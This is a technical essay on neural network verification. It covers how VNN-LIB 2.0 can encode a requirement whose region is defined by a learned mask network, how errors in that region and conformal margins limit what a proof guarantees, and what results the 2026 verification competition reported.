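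The new version of VNN-LIB has a complete grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and Roy and colleagues checked both for consistency in Agda. ONNX, the network format, has no mathematical definition and keeps changing. They therefore list what any network format must provide, such as its numeric types and the function that each network file computes, and define the meaning of a query in those terms. This way, VNN-LIB doesn't need a new version whenever ONNX does.

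Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements, although Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same as before. The grammar lets a query multiply two variables but has no sines or cosines, so the designers of the power-grid benchmark would still have to put those into the network. According to Daggitt and colleagues, few verifiers support nonlinear conditions anyway.

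### The mask formula as a query

The general beak requirement says that for all x and x′, if no pixel i changes by more than mᵢ(x), the network must give both pictures the same class. Xie and colleagues' language NESAL could express this, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it has no public implementation. With the mask m as a second network, the grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 has what each part of the formula needs:

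| Part of the formula | In VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|
| for all x, x′ | not available, so the query describes a counterexample |
| f(x) and f(x′) | two declarations joined by `equal-to` |
| m(x) | a further network, with its input set equal to x pixel by pixel |
| \|x′ᵢ − xᵢ\| ≤ mᵢ(x) | two linear inequalities |
| for every i | not available, so the inequalities appear once per pixel |
| same class | comparisons of scores, joined by `and` and `or` |

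For the two-pixel birds, the whole query fits on a page. The first score is for "bird" and the second for "not a bird". After a line that gives the version, it reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [2])
  (declare-output Y2 real [2]))
(declare-network m
  (declare-input XM real [2])
  (declare-output M real [2]))

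; the original is image A or image B
(assert (or (and (== X[0] 0.5) (== X[1] 1.0))
            (and (== X[0] 1.0) (== X[1] 0.5))))

; the changed picture is a valid image
(assert (and (>= X2[0] 0.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)
             (>= X2[1] 0.0) (<= X2[1] 1.0)))

; the mask network receives the original
(assert (and (== XM[0] X[0]) (== XM[1] X[1])))

; no pixel changes by more than its mask value
(assert (and (<= (- X2[0] X[0]) M[0]) (<= (- X[0] X2[0]) M[0])
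             (<= (- X2[1] X[1]) M[1]) (<= (- X[1] X2[1]) M[1])))

; the class changes
(assert (or (and (> Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y2[1] Y2[0]))
            (and (> Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y2[0] Y2[1]))))
```

The bad network answers "bird" when the second pixel is at least 0.4, so its scores could be x₂ for "bird" and a constant 0.4 for "not a bird". If X is image B, (1, 0.5), the mask network from the NESAL example returns M = (0, 1). X2 can then be (1, 0), which lowers the "bird" score from 0.5 to 0 and makes every assertion true, so the verifier finds the failure. The good network's "bird" score is the sum of the pixels, and its "not a bird" score is a constant 0.8. The sum never falls below 1, so the query has no solution.

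The last assertion uses strict inequalities because, with `>=` throughout, any original with two equal scores would count as a counterexample, even with no change to the picture. A and B don't have equal scores, but the problem would arise if X could be any image. To allow any image, the user replaces the first assertion with the range 0 to 1 for each pixel.

Everything in this query is linear apart from the networks, so it doesn't depend on the rarely supported nonlinear conditions, but it would be very long for real photographs. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With X free, each value needs seven comparisons (four for the two ranges, one for the copy and two for the mask), or more than a million in total, and the condition on 200 species adds about 80,000. The new format has done little to address the complaint that queries are too long.

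A compiler can write those million comparisons. In Vehicle, the general requirement takes a few lines on top of the earlier definitions:

```
@network
beak : Image -> Image

@property
general : Bool
general = forall x y .
  valid x and valid y and allowed (beak x) (y - x) =>
    (forall s . wins x s => wins y s)
```

The network call `beak x` replaces the dataset entry `masks ! k`, and the requirement no longer depends on a list of photographs. The requirement appears to stay within Vehicle's limits, since both pictures go directly into the networks and both are quantified with "for all".

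Two rules could still make it hard to combine networks. A query can't compare numbers of different types, so a classifier that uses 32-bit numbers can't be combined with a beak network that uses 16-bit ones unless the user declares everything as `real`, which lets the verifier ignore rounding. The verifier should also reject network files made for different versions of ONNX's set of operations. Someone who downloads a beak network may therefore have to convert it first.

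### Support in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both formats. Another four, in the extended track, came only in the new format. These four had 50 queries each, making up 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries. Ladner and colleagues don't describe them yet, but the benchmarks' names suggest comparisons between two aircraft networks, monotonicity, inputs of more than one kind, and a nonlinear condition for cruise control. None appears to use a second network to define where an image may change.

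The tools could handle most of the new files and used the old version for the rest. The four new benchmarks had no old version. PyRAT's developers extended their tool to queries with several inputs and networks. They entered every benchmark, as did the αβ-CROWN, n2v and vibecheck teams. Two people built vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so writing a verifier that accepts the new format no longer takes a large team. CORA's developers entered the two new aircraft benchmarks. SobolBox still accepted only version 1.0, and Agate's reader couldn't process strict inequalities, so it would have failed on the mask query above.

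A verifier can also read version 2.0 without supporting all of its features. The standard lets a verifier declare that it accepts only queries with a single network, so its developers can switch to the new version before adding other features, or without ever adding them. A new VNN-LIB database installs each registered verifier and records which features it reports, which should make it easier to find one that accepts a query with three networks. The organisers plan to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

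### Where "beak" gets its meaning

The line `beak : Image -> Image` requires a network that takes a picture and returns a value for each pixel. The compiler can check this, but it can't check whether the values mark a beak. A network that returns 0 for every pixel has the right type, but using it means that no pixel is allowed to change, so every classifier satisfies the requirement.

VNN-LIB 2.0 treats networks the same way. A declaration gives a network's name and the sizes of its inputs and outputs, and the user supplies the file when running the verifier. Roy and colleagues chose this deliberately, and Vehicle's documentation gives a good reason for it, which is that the same specification can then test several candidate networks. Users want this for the classifier, but replacing the file for `beak` changes the requirement without changing the text of the specification, so a reader also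 needs that file to know what the verifier proved.

The same is true of the dataset version, where the mask files define "beak". A language can let the specification use the word and can translate it correctly into every query, but someone still has to draw the masks or train the network, and decide that the result is good enough to count as a beak.

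## What a proof is worth when a learned model defines its terms

Suppose a beak detector marks a rectangle in a photograph of a sparrow, and a verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer whatever appears inside the rectangle. The proof applies to the beak only if the beak is inside the rectangle, and the verifier can't check that.

Let R be the region the detector marks and R\* the pixels that really show the beak. If "hidden" means that anything may appear there, the verifier proves

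for all x′ that differ from x only inside R: N(x′) = N(x).

The user wanted the same statement with R\* in place of R. By the monotonicity lemma, this follows if R contains R\*. The full guarantee is therefore that if the marked region contains the whole beak, hiding the beak doesn't change the answer.

### Sound and complete for which statement?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that users can state requirements in plain English "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Their program leaves the verifier unchanged, so a sound and complete verifier remains sound and complete for the grounded specification, but neither property is guaranteed for the sentence the user typed.

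In the two-pixel bird example, one misplaced mark leads a perfect verifier to pass a bad network and fail a good one. The beak in image B = (1, 0.5) is pixel 2, but suppose the detector marks pixel 1. The bad network answers "bird" whenever pixel 2 is at least 0.4, so the verifier proves that changing pixel 1 makes no difference. But the network doesn't meet the requirement, because hiding the real beak can produce (1, 0), which it doesn't classify as a bird. The good network answers "bird" whenever the pixels add up to at least 0.8. It meets the requirement on B, but the verifier changes pixel 1 and returns the counterexample (0, 0.5).

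The program asks the user to approve each region and returns "unknown" if the user refuses. If the user never made a mistake, this check would restore soundness but not completeness, because the program would return "unknown" for every photograph with a rejected region. With the best single setting, that would be 45 photographs in 100.

### Which mistakes do harm

Toledo and colleagues distinguish the effects of a wrong region by the tool that uses it: testing tools report false positives, and verifiers give false guarantees. The way in which the region is wrong matters too:

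| Marked region | If the verifier finds a proof | If it finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the beak and more | the requirement holds | possibly a false alarm |
| Lies inside the beak but misses part of it | the requirement may be false | the requirement is false |
| Lies partly or wholly elsewhere and misses some of the beak | the requirement may be false | possibly a false alarm |
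| Is empty | the requirement may be false | cannot happen |

(This is for a region where anything may appear. For a uniform change of brightness, a region that is too large gives no assurance either.)

False alarms are the less serious mistake because a person can check them by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the real beak in the counterexample and running the network again. If the answer is still wrong, the failure is real. A proof provides no image to check, so a false assurance can go unnoticed.

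This makes one detail of the loose setting look unwise. If the detector marks the beak and also, by mistake, its nostril, the program deletes the rectangle around the beak and keeps the one around the nostril. Someone who cares mainly about proofs would rather keep the larger rectangle.

### A thousand photographs

Elboher and colleagues don't report how often a verifier can prove their queries, so the figures here are partly assumed. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 550 have the right rectangle. If the verifier proves 60% of queries whether the rectangle is right or wrong, it returns 600 proofs, of which 330 are about beaks and 270 are about something else. The verifier's output looks the same for both.

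The assumption of equal rates is convenient but probably false. A query whose rectangle covers only a patch of sky should be easy to prove, because a decent classifier ignores the sky. If the verifier proved 80% of the queries with wrong rectangles and 44% of the others, the total would still be about 600, but 360 of those proofs would be for wrong rectangles. Rectangles around the whole bird would instead lower the proof rate for wrong rectangles, because those queries are very hard to prove. Any proof of one would also cover the beak. The evaluation labels each result only as true or false, so it doesn't show how many of the errors are harmful, like the rectangle on the sky.

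The 270 proofs aren't all false assurances, since the classifier may happen to meet the beak requirement on those photographs. If it fails the requirement on 20% of photographs, and equally often where the detector is wrong, about 54 of the 270 give a false assurance.

### Asking a person or a second model

User approval could prevent most misdirected proofs. If the user accepts every correct rectangle and catches 90% of the wrong ones, 45 wrong rectangles remain. At the same proof rate, they lead to 27 misdirected proofs alongside the 330 good ones, or about 8% of all proofs. But the 90% is a guess, because Elboher and colleagues didn't evaluate the approval step. Users must also catch subtler errors than a rectangle on the wrong object. A rectangle that cuts off the tip of the beak looks nearly right, yet the proof doesn't cover changes to the tip.

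A second model could do the checking. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, 2025) describes such a check for robots. A model that handles both pictures and text lists the objects in a scene, and a detector draws a rectangle around each object it finds. The same model then looks inside each rectangle and either names the listed object it shows or rejects the detection. On 100 photographs of everyday scenes, with GPT-4o as the checker, the share of detections that were right rose from 52% to 68%, but the share of real objects found fell from 41% to 32%.

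These figures imply that the check removed roughly 60% of the wrong detections and a fifth of the right ones. If the same rates applied to the thousand birds, 429 right and 180 wrong rectangles would remain, and about 30% of the proofs would still be about the wrong thing, compared with 45% before. That may be optimistic, because Pätzold and colleagues had let the detector return up to one and a half rectangles per described object, which left many extra rectangles for the check to remove. With one rectangle per object, the check raised the share of right detections only from 62% to 66%.

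Stricter checkers didn't help much. Grok-2 rejected 72% of the detections, compared with GPT-4o's 47%, but 30% of those it accepted were wrong. Some of that 30% may be an artefact of the scoring, which had to match free descriptions to a fixed list of categories. The rest suggests that many wrong detections are hard for a second model to catch. The checker is also given only the part of the image inside the rectangle, so it can't easily detect that part of the object is missing.

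### Agreement between several searches

Another idea is to trust a region only if several searches find it. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) give one detector four wordings of the same request, such as "beak" and "a photo of beak", and measure how well the best rectangles overlap. They use the overlap to correct a chatbot's answers about whether an object is in a picture. For the chatbot LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on questions about absent objects chosen to be confusing, but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on questions about randomly chosen absent objects.

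Those results concern whether an object is present, but a verifier needs its exact location. Two rectangles count as agreeing if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. Two 20 × 20 rectangles, one of them 6 pixels to the right of the other, share 280 of 520 pixels, or 54%, so they agree. But if the first fits the beak exactly, the second leaves out 30% of it. The rectangles can also agree and all be wrong, because a detector that mistakes a twig for a beak may well do so in all four wordings.

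When the candidate rectangles differ, a better approach is to check them all. The verifier runs one query per rectangle, and the photograph passes only if the verifier proves every one. If it passes and any of the rectangles contains the beak, the requirement holds, even if nobody knows which rectangle that is. At least one of the settings that Elboher and colleagues tried was right in 83% of cases, and a program could reach that figure by checking every setting's rectangle. But the classifier must also withstand having each wrong rectangle hidden. That would be hopeless if one rectangle covered the whole bird, so the program would have to discard such rectangles without discarding the right ones.

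### Enlarging the region by a measured margin

None of these checks gives a probability that the region contains the beak. Conformal prediction does, by measuring how far the detector tends to miss:

1. People outline the beak in n photographs that the detector wasn't trained on.
2. For each photograph, a program finds the smallest margin, in pixels, that the detector's region needs in order to contain the whole outline.
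3. The user picks an acceptable error rate α. The program sorts the margins from smallest to largest and takes the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. It adds this margin to the detector's region in every new photograph.

With 99 photographs and α = 0.1, the program takes the 90th smallest margin. If a new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, the margin it needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 margins. The chance that the 90th margin is enough is therefore at least 90%. This holds however good or bad the detector is, but a poor detector gets a wide margin.

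Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, applied this to medical images. For a network that outlines polyps in the bowel, the regions had to grow as follows:

| Confidence | Share of the polyp's pixels to be covered | Average growth in area |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.0 times |
| 95% | 90% | 3.1 times |
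| 95% | 99.9% | 4.8 times |

The lenient rows are of little use for a proof, because the verifier holds every missed pixel fixed. For a beak of fewer than 1,000 pixels, 99.9% coverage means covering every pixel. The jump between 90% and 95% probably comes from images in which the network missed a distant part of the polyp. Mossina and Friedrich note that only a large margin can recover such parts.

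A beak detector that is right 55% of the time would need a much wider margin. To reach 90%, the margin must also be wide enough for most of the photographs in which the detector chose the wrong place, and the widened rectangle may then cover most of the picture. Even a modest margin changes what is being verified. Adding 10 pixels on each side of a 20 × 20 rectangle quadruples its area, so 4,800 input values vary instead of 1,200. On a small bird, the larger rectangle may hide the whole head, and many good classifiers would fail.

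In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate how many of a detector's rectangles to keep and then how much to enlarge them. With the detector DETR and a 5% error rate for location, they kept 19 to 26 rectangles per photograph on average. To contain whole objects, the sides had to grow by a factor of about 1.6, which makes the area about two and a half times as large. With another detector, YOLOv8, the sides grew almost fourfold even at a 10% error rate.

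The evaluation uses the true annotations to match the kept rectangles to objects. A new photograph has no annotations, so a user would know only that one of the rectangles probably contains the beak, and the verifier would again have to check every candidate. A search for beaks alone should return fewer than 26 rectangles, since DETR detected all kinds of everyday objects.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* that their guarantee covers only objects that the detector finds. If it misses the beak, there is no box to enlarge. They also calibrate each type of object separately. This would matter for beaks, because 95% average coverage over cars, chairs and birds could conceal much lower coverage for small parts of animals. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that when the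 type of object is uncertain, the margin must be large enough for whichever candidate type needs the largest one. This problem doesn't arise when a user asks about beaks, because the user has already specified the type.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) criticises added margins because they guarantee only that the region contains the object, not that it fits closely. It instead offers a set of candidate outlines, at least one of which probably fits well. But a proof needs the region to contain the whole object, and an outline that fits closely can still leave out the tip of a bird's beak.

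Searching for counterexamples requires shrinking the region instead of enlarging it. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks a region until, with a stated probability, at most a chosen share of it lies outside the object. If that share is set to zero, then with that probability the region lies inside the beak and any counterexample is a real failure. One could look for proofs on the enlarged region and for counterexamples on the shrunken one. Photographs on which neither search succeeds would stay undecided.

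### What a proof on an enlarged region guarantees

It would be natural to read a 90% margin as meaning that 90% of the proofs are right, but this doesn't follow. A false assurance needs a proof on a photograph where the requirement is false. If the region contains the beak, a proof makes the requirement true, so a false assurance can occur only where the region misses part of the beak:

P(proof, and requirement false) ≤ P(region misses part of the beak) ≤ α.

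This is a share of all photographs. A user who looks only at the proofs has to divide by the share p of photographs for which the verifier finds one:

P(requirement false, given a proof) ≤ α / p.

If α = 0.1 and the verifier proves p = 60% of the queries, up to 17% of the proofs may be false assurances. The limit rises to 50% if the verifier proves only 20% of the queries, and to 100% if it proves 10%, which makes the limit uninformative. These are worst cases, but false assurances may well be overrepresented among the proofs, because regions that miss the bird are easy to prove.

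A stricter α doesn't always lower the limit, because it widens the margin, which leads to fewer proofs. If going from α = 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the proof rate from 60% to 20%, the limit rises from 17% to 25%. To bring it down to 1% with a proof rate of 60%, α would have to be 0.006. That requires at least 166 outlined photographs and a detector that almost never misplaces the beak by much.

The probability is also an average over images, so a 90% margin might contain the beak in 99% of the pictures of herons and 60% of the pictures of wrens. Andéol et al. and Timans et al. both cite results showing that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual image without further assumptions. The guarantee may also no longer hold if the new photographs come from a different camera or season. The conclusion about beaks is therefore statistical, even though the verifier's part of the argument is exact.

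### When both networks miss the same sign

A specification network may fail on the same inputs as the network under test. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data "to avoid systematic errors", but they didn't test whether this works.

In their example, f must brake whenever g detects a stop sign. If the verifier proves this for every picture, any stop sign that f ignores must be one that g misses. So if g misses 2% of stop signs, f fails on at most 2%, but the same proof can hold for very different failure rates up to that limit. If g's misses are no harder for f than other signs, f might fail on 3% of them, which is 0.06% of all signs. If f ignores every sign that g misses, it fails on the full 2%, about 33 times as many.

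The study of false positives by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured shared errors by having nine other classifiers judge a digit network's altered images. A person judged 616 of the network's new answers to be real mistakes, and at least three of the nine classifiers gave the same wrong answer on 13 of them (2%). That is reassuring, but handwritten digits are easy to classify and the alterations were faint. The detections that passed every checker in the robot study are less reassuring.

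Characterizers and concept maps make shared errors almost unavoidable because they take their input from the tested network's own features. If the network's early layers garble a picture, the same garbled features determine both the network's answer and whether the concept counts as present, and different training data can't fix that.

For birds, the detector and the classifier are likely to fail together on photographs that are difficult for any model, such as those where the bird is small, blurred or half-turned. In the thousand photographs, 54 of the 270 misdirected proofs gave a false assurance when the two kinds of failure were unrelated. That number would rise to 135 if the classifier failed the beak requirement on half of the photographs that the detector got wrong. A user can estimate this overlap for a particular pair of models by outlining a few hundred beaks by hand, running the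 verifier on those outlines, and counting how often the classifier fails on photographs that the detector also got wrong.

### Choosing ε is a judgement too

A defender of uniform perturbation sets can fairly say that an ε-box avoids these problems. Anyone can check by subtraction whether an image is in the box, so there is no detector to distrust and no α to divide by p. It also seems odd to reason exactly about infinitely many images when, one time in ten, they may show the wrong thing.

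The counter-reply is that people care about an ε-box only because they believe every picture in it shows the same thing, and the verifier doesn't check that belief either. The belief can be badly wrong, as it was for a digit network that Tramèr and colleagues tested, whose guarantee also covered images that people read as a different number. The guarantee that the network's answer is right was therefore also conditional on every image in the box showing the same digit.

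I find the counter-reply correct but incomplete, because the two judgements aren't equally risky.

 ε is a single number for the whole collection, and a person can look at a few dozen altered pictures to see whether it is too large. A detector makes a fresh judgement about every photograph. At a small ε, the belief that nothing important changes is also very likely to be true.

A small ε doesn't hide a beak, however, and with an ε large enough to hide one, the belief is plainly false. The uniform rule that hides every possible 20 × 20 square in turn does cover the beak. It needs no detector, only the assumption that no beak is larger than the square. If a verifier can prove that the classifier satisfies this rule, the proof is worth more than one about a detected rectangle. If the classifier fails because some square hides the wing, the user still has to find the beak and accept the risk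 that comes with finding it.

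## Checking single inputs or all inputs

Suppose someone exactly outlines the beak in one photograph, and a verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer whatever appears inside the outline. The proof covers every version of that photograph in which the beak is hidden, but no other photographs. A car has to brake for stop signs that nobody has photographed yet, so the rule "brake whenever a stop sign is in view" applies to every picture the camera could take.

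It is hard to build a global proof from many local ones. In the five-dimensional ACAS Xu region that Geng and colleagues studied, boxes around three chosen points covered 4% of the space. Covering the space is even harder for photographs, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Comparing two runs in one query

For a local property, the network's answer for the original photograph is known before the search starts, so a single run on an altered version can reveal a violation. The stop-sign rule also needs only one picture because it specifies the required answer. The general beak requirement is only that two pictures get the same answer, so no single picture can violate it.

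Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, turn such comparisons into ordinary queries. They place copies of the tested network between two small networks, which they construct by hand so that they compute exactly what the requirement says. For global robustness, where a small change to any input may change the scores only slightly, the combined network works like this:

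1. Its input is a box containing any valid x and any change τ whose entries lie between −δ and δ.
2. The first small network outputs x and x + τ, with the latter clipped to the valid range.
3. Two copies of the tested network f compute the scores y and y′.
4. The last small network computes ε − maxⱼ |yⱼ − y′ⱼ|.

The property holds exactly when this last number is never negative. For example, suppose the input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1, with f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and δ = 0.1. If ε = 0.15, then x = 0.7 and τ = 0.1 form a counterexample, because they give the scores 0.4 and 0.6 and the number is −0.05. If ε = 0.2, the property holds because f never changes by more than twice the change in x.

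The definition uses scores because requiring the same class would be too strict. If any two brightnesses within 0.1 of each other had to have the same class, then 0 would have the same class as 0.1, 0.1 the same as 0.2, and so on up to 1, so only a network that gives every input the same class would pass. Another remedy that Boetius and Leue describe is to add an answer meaning "not robust here" and accept any pair in which it appears. A network that always gives this answer also passes, so it is necessary to count how often a network gives it on real pictures.

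The same chain can ruin the beak requirement if a learned mask is used on every possible input. The two-pixel mask network from earlier lets the darker pixel change by up to twice the difference in brightness. This allows the steps

(0.1, 0.2) → (0, 0.2) → (0.4, 0.2) → (0.4, 0.6).

Each step must preserve the answer, so the first and last images must get the same answer. But the good network, which requires the pixels to add up to 0.8, correctly gives them different answers. Further steps link every image whose pixels differ, so only a network that gives all these images the same answer can pass. A correct mask would be empty for images without a beak, which would stop the chain there.

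Hand-built encodings need checking too. Boetius and Leue's encoding of monotonicity, in which a score must not rise when input i rises, puts the two values of input i in order but lets all the other inputs differ. If two loan applicants have equal incomes and different debts, the rule applies in both directions, so their scores must be equal. A network therefore passes only if its score ignores everything except income. Requiring all other inputs to match in both runs fixes the encoding and reduces the number of varying inputs from 2n to n + 1. Experiments would probably have exposed the error, but Boetius and Leue ran none.

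### Most inputs are not pictures

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 × 28 greyscale images with 256 levels of brightness, and nearly all of them look like television static. A specification that covers every input fails if the verifier finds a single counterexample, but nobody can say what the right output for static would be. This is why experts rejected the counterexamples that Cheng and colleagues found for Audi's driving network.

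Checking all inputs makes more sense when every combination of input values is meaningful. In the competition benchmark cersyve, a controller's state consists of two to six numbers, and the requirement must hold throughout a bounded state space. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

For pictures, someone has to define which inputs are realistic. The methods described so far do this in different ways:

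| Restriction | Can one check whether a new picture is covered? | Effect on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around stored pictures | yes, by subtraction | one query per picture |
| Observed ranges of feature values | yes, by running the early layers | only the late layers remain |
| Activation pattern | yes, by running the network | fewer ReLU cases to split |
| Autoencoder that must recognise the picture | yes, by running the autoencoder | another network, with every pixel free |
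| Generator that draws the picture | only by searching for matching latent numbers | another network, with few free inputs |

*Generate and Verify* (2020) takes the last approach, checking a perception network over a meaningful range of scene configurations. For the car, a configuration could include whether there is a stop sign and how far away it is. The specification would then not need a detector to decide when the rule applies, provided the generator draws the sign it is told to draw, but the proof would cover only generated pictures.

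An autoencoder comes closer to the original rule because it can accept or reject any frame. Xie and colleagues mention networks that recognise the underlying data distribution as one kind of specification network. But if the autoencoder rejects signs covered in snow, the specification leaves them out without warning. One can measure how much it leaves out by running the autoencoder on new photographs of real signs and counting how many it accepts. Geng and colleagues did a similar count for handwritten digits and found that 84% of the new images of a 1 followed the pattern for which they had a proof.

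A car could also run the autoencoder while driving, like Cheng and colleagues' monitor, whereas a generator offers no such quick check.

### What 300 local proofs establish

Local proofs can support a conclusion about other photographs from the same source if the verified ones are a random sample. Suppose the verifier can find a proof for a share p of the source's photographs. The chance that it finds one for each of 300 random photographs is p³⁰⁰, which is at most 4.9% if p is 0.99 or less. If it finds all 300 proofs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it can find a proof for at least 99% of the source's photographs.

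One failure among the 300 photographs lowers this to about 98.4%, and getting back to 99% with one failure takes 473 photographs. Timeouts count as failures because p is the share of photographs with a proof, so the share on which the property is true may be higher.

This would allow the beak requirement to be checked without the detector. Someone could outline the beaks in 300 random photographs by hand, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If the verifier proved the requirement for all 300 outlines, the requirement would hold for at least about 99% of photographs from the same source, including those that nobody has outlined. If it proved the requirement for only 240, the lower bound would be about 76%.

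The calculation depends on the source of the photographs staying the same. Suppose all 300 photographs show birds at garden feeders in daylight, and the user then installs a camera that takes a tenth of its pictures at dusk. If the classifier fails on all the dusk pictures, the share that meet the requirement could drop to 89%. A larger sample of daylight photographs wouldn't have revealed these failures.

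The photographs must also be independent. Three hundred frames from a ten-second video of one heron provide little more evidence than one photograph. And the bound does not protect against an attacker, who can look for pictures in the remaining 1%.

For a car, 99% is far too low. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and 1% of that is 1,080. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the failures would probably come in bursts, but one burst in front of a stop sign is enough to cause an accident. Supporting a figure of 99.9999% this way would require about three million successful proofs in a row. At ten seconds each, they would take nearly a year on one machine. A global proof could cover the whole region with one query, though a verifier might not be able to finish it.

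### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The 2026 competition report includes one large sample of local proofs. Its source is a set of six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained specifically to be easier to verify. The verifier αβ-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs with a tolerance of 2/255:

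| Network | Correct on the original image | Proved correct on the whole box | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

With 10,000 images, the sampling error is below one percentage point, so the timeouts are the larger source of uncertainty. The standard network is correct and robust on 66.0% to 72.6% of the images, and the wider one on 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be robust on more images, even though the verifier proved robustness on fewer of them.

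The competition's own benchmarks use fewer images and usually shorter time limits. These are the best results on the main image benchmarks, with one exception explained below:

| Benchmark | Network | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
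| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection | small version of YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Hard queries from Kaulen's networks | six convolutional networks | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Nearly all of these queries use ε-boxes. The queries are not random samples, so the bound for 300 photographs doesn't apply to them. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify, and Kaulen deliberately included 18 queries that had timed out at 1,000 seconds.

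The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. αβ-CROWN decided every query for VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, but left 77 queries undecided for the smallest networks. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations than convolutional networks, and these operations are harder for verifiers to bound.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, in about a second each where times are listed. The competition accepted these proofs because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. For these reasons, the table gives αβ-CROWN's result for the transformers instead of ACT's.

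No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. Judging by the order of the queries, eight of the nine undecided queries use the smallest tolerance, where a proof is most likely to exist.

### How free pixels change the difficulty

The VGGNet-16 benchmark comes closest to a beak query, because its queries let anywhere from one input value to all of them vary. αβ-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds on each of the first 15 queries and 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on each of the last three. Ladner and colleagues don't list how many values vary in each query, but the slow queries probably have the most.

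The times for VGGNet-16 don't show how long a query that hides a 20 × 20 beak would take. Such a query lets only 0.8% of the input values vary, which suggests a quick answer, but it lets them vary over their whole range.

The colours allowed in the hidden area affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the area's size. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose hidden neurons output only −1 or +1, like those in the traffic-sign benchmark. Checking their robustness takes polynomial time if every hidden pixel has the same colour, but is NP-complete if each pixel can vary independently.

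When the patch has a single colour c, each neuron in the first layer computes a sum of the form mc + q, so it can switch at only one colour, −q/m. Between two neighbouring switching colours, no neuron in any layer changes, so the network's answer stays the same. Testing every switching colour and one colour in each gap, including the gaps at the two ends, is therefore enough. With 1,000 neurons in the first layer, this takes at most 2,001 runs of the network for each position of the patch.

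(Goyal and Dutta's printed procedure tests only the switching colours and one colour below them. It can miss a neuron that is on up to c = 0.5 and off above it, because that neuron is still on at 0.5. Testing the gaps fixes this and keeps the time polynomial.)

When pixels can vary independently, Goyal and Dutta construct a network in which a bright pixel represents "true" and a dark one "false". Finding a harmful patch then means solving an arbitrary logic puzzle. A 20 × 20 greyscale patch has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations of bright and dark. This is a worst case, because real bird classifiers aren't built to encode logic puzzles.

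The shortcut for a single colour doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks, because their values keep changing between switching points and later layers add new switching points. But the verifier still only has to split the range of one number, so a user who would accept a plain grey patch as "hidden" should specify that instead of allowing any appearance.

### How extra networks change the difficulty

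Putting a generator in front of the classifier makes the combined network larger but can make the query easier, because few inputs are left to vary. In 2026, tools decided all 72 queries about generated slanted digits and all 60 about the taxiing aircraft. They also decided 20 of the 21 queries about generated pictures of a vehicle, although those networks have up to 68 million parameters.

Splitting explains much of this. Halving the range of each of the taxiing network's four inputs gives 16 smaller boxes, whereas halving the ranges of 3,072 pixel values gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without splitting, proved 14 of the 59 taxiing properties that hold. αβ-CROWN, PyRAT and several other tools that split proved all 59.

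Checking a property takes more computation when it involves a second network or a second run. Three tools, including PyRAT and vibecheck, decided all 186 of the ordinary ACAS Xu queries. One of the new benchmarks appears to compare two such networks in each query, with a similar time limit. αβ-CROWN decided all 50 of its queries, with 46 proofs and four counterexamples, but PyRAT decided only 40 and vibecheck 38. The properties also differ, so the second network may not be the only reason for the lower scores, but its ReLUs do double the number of undecided cases.

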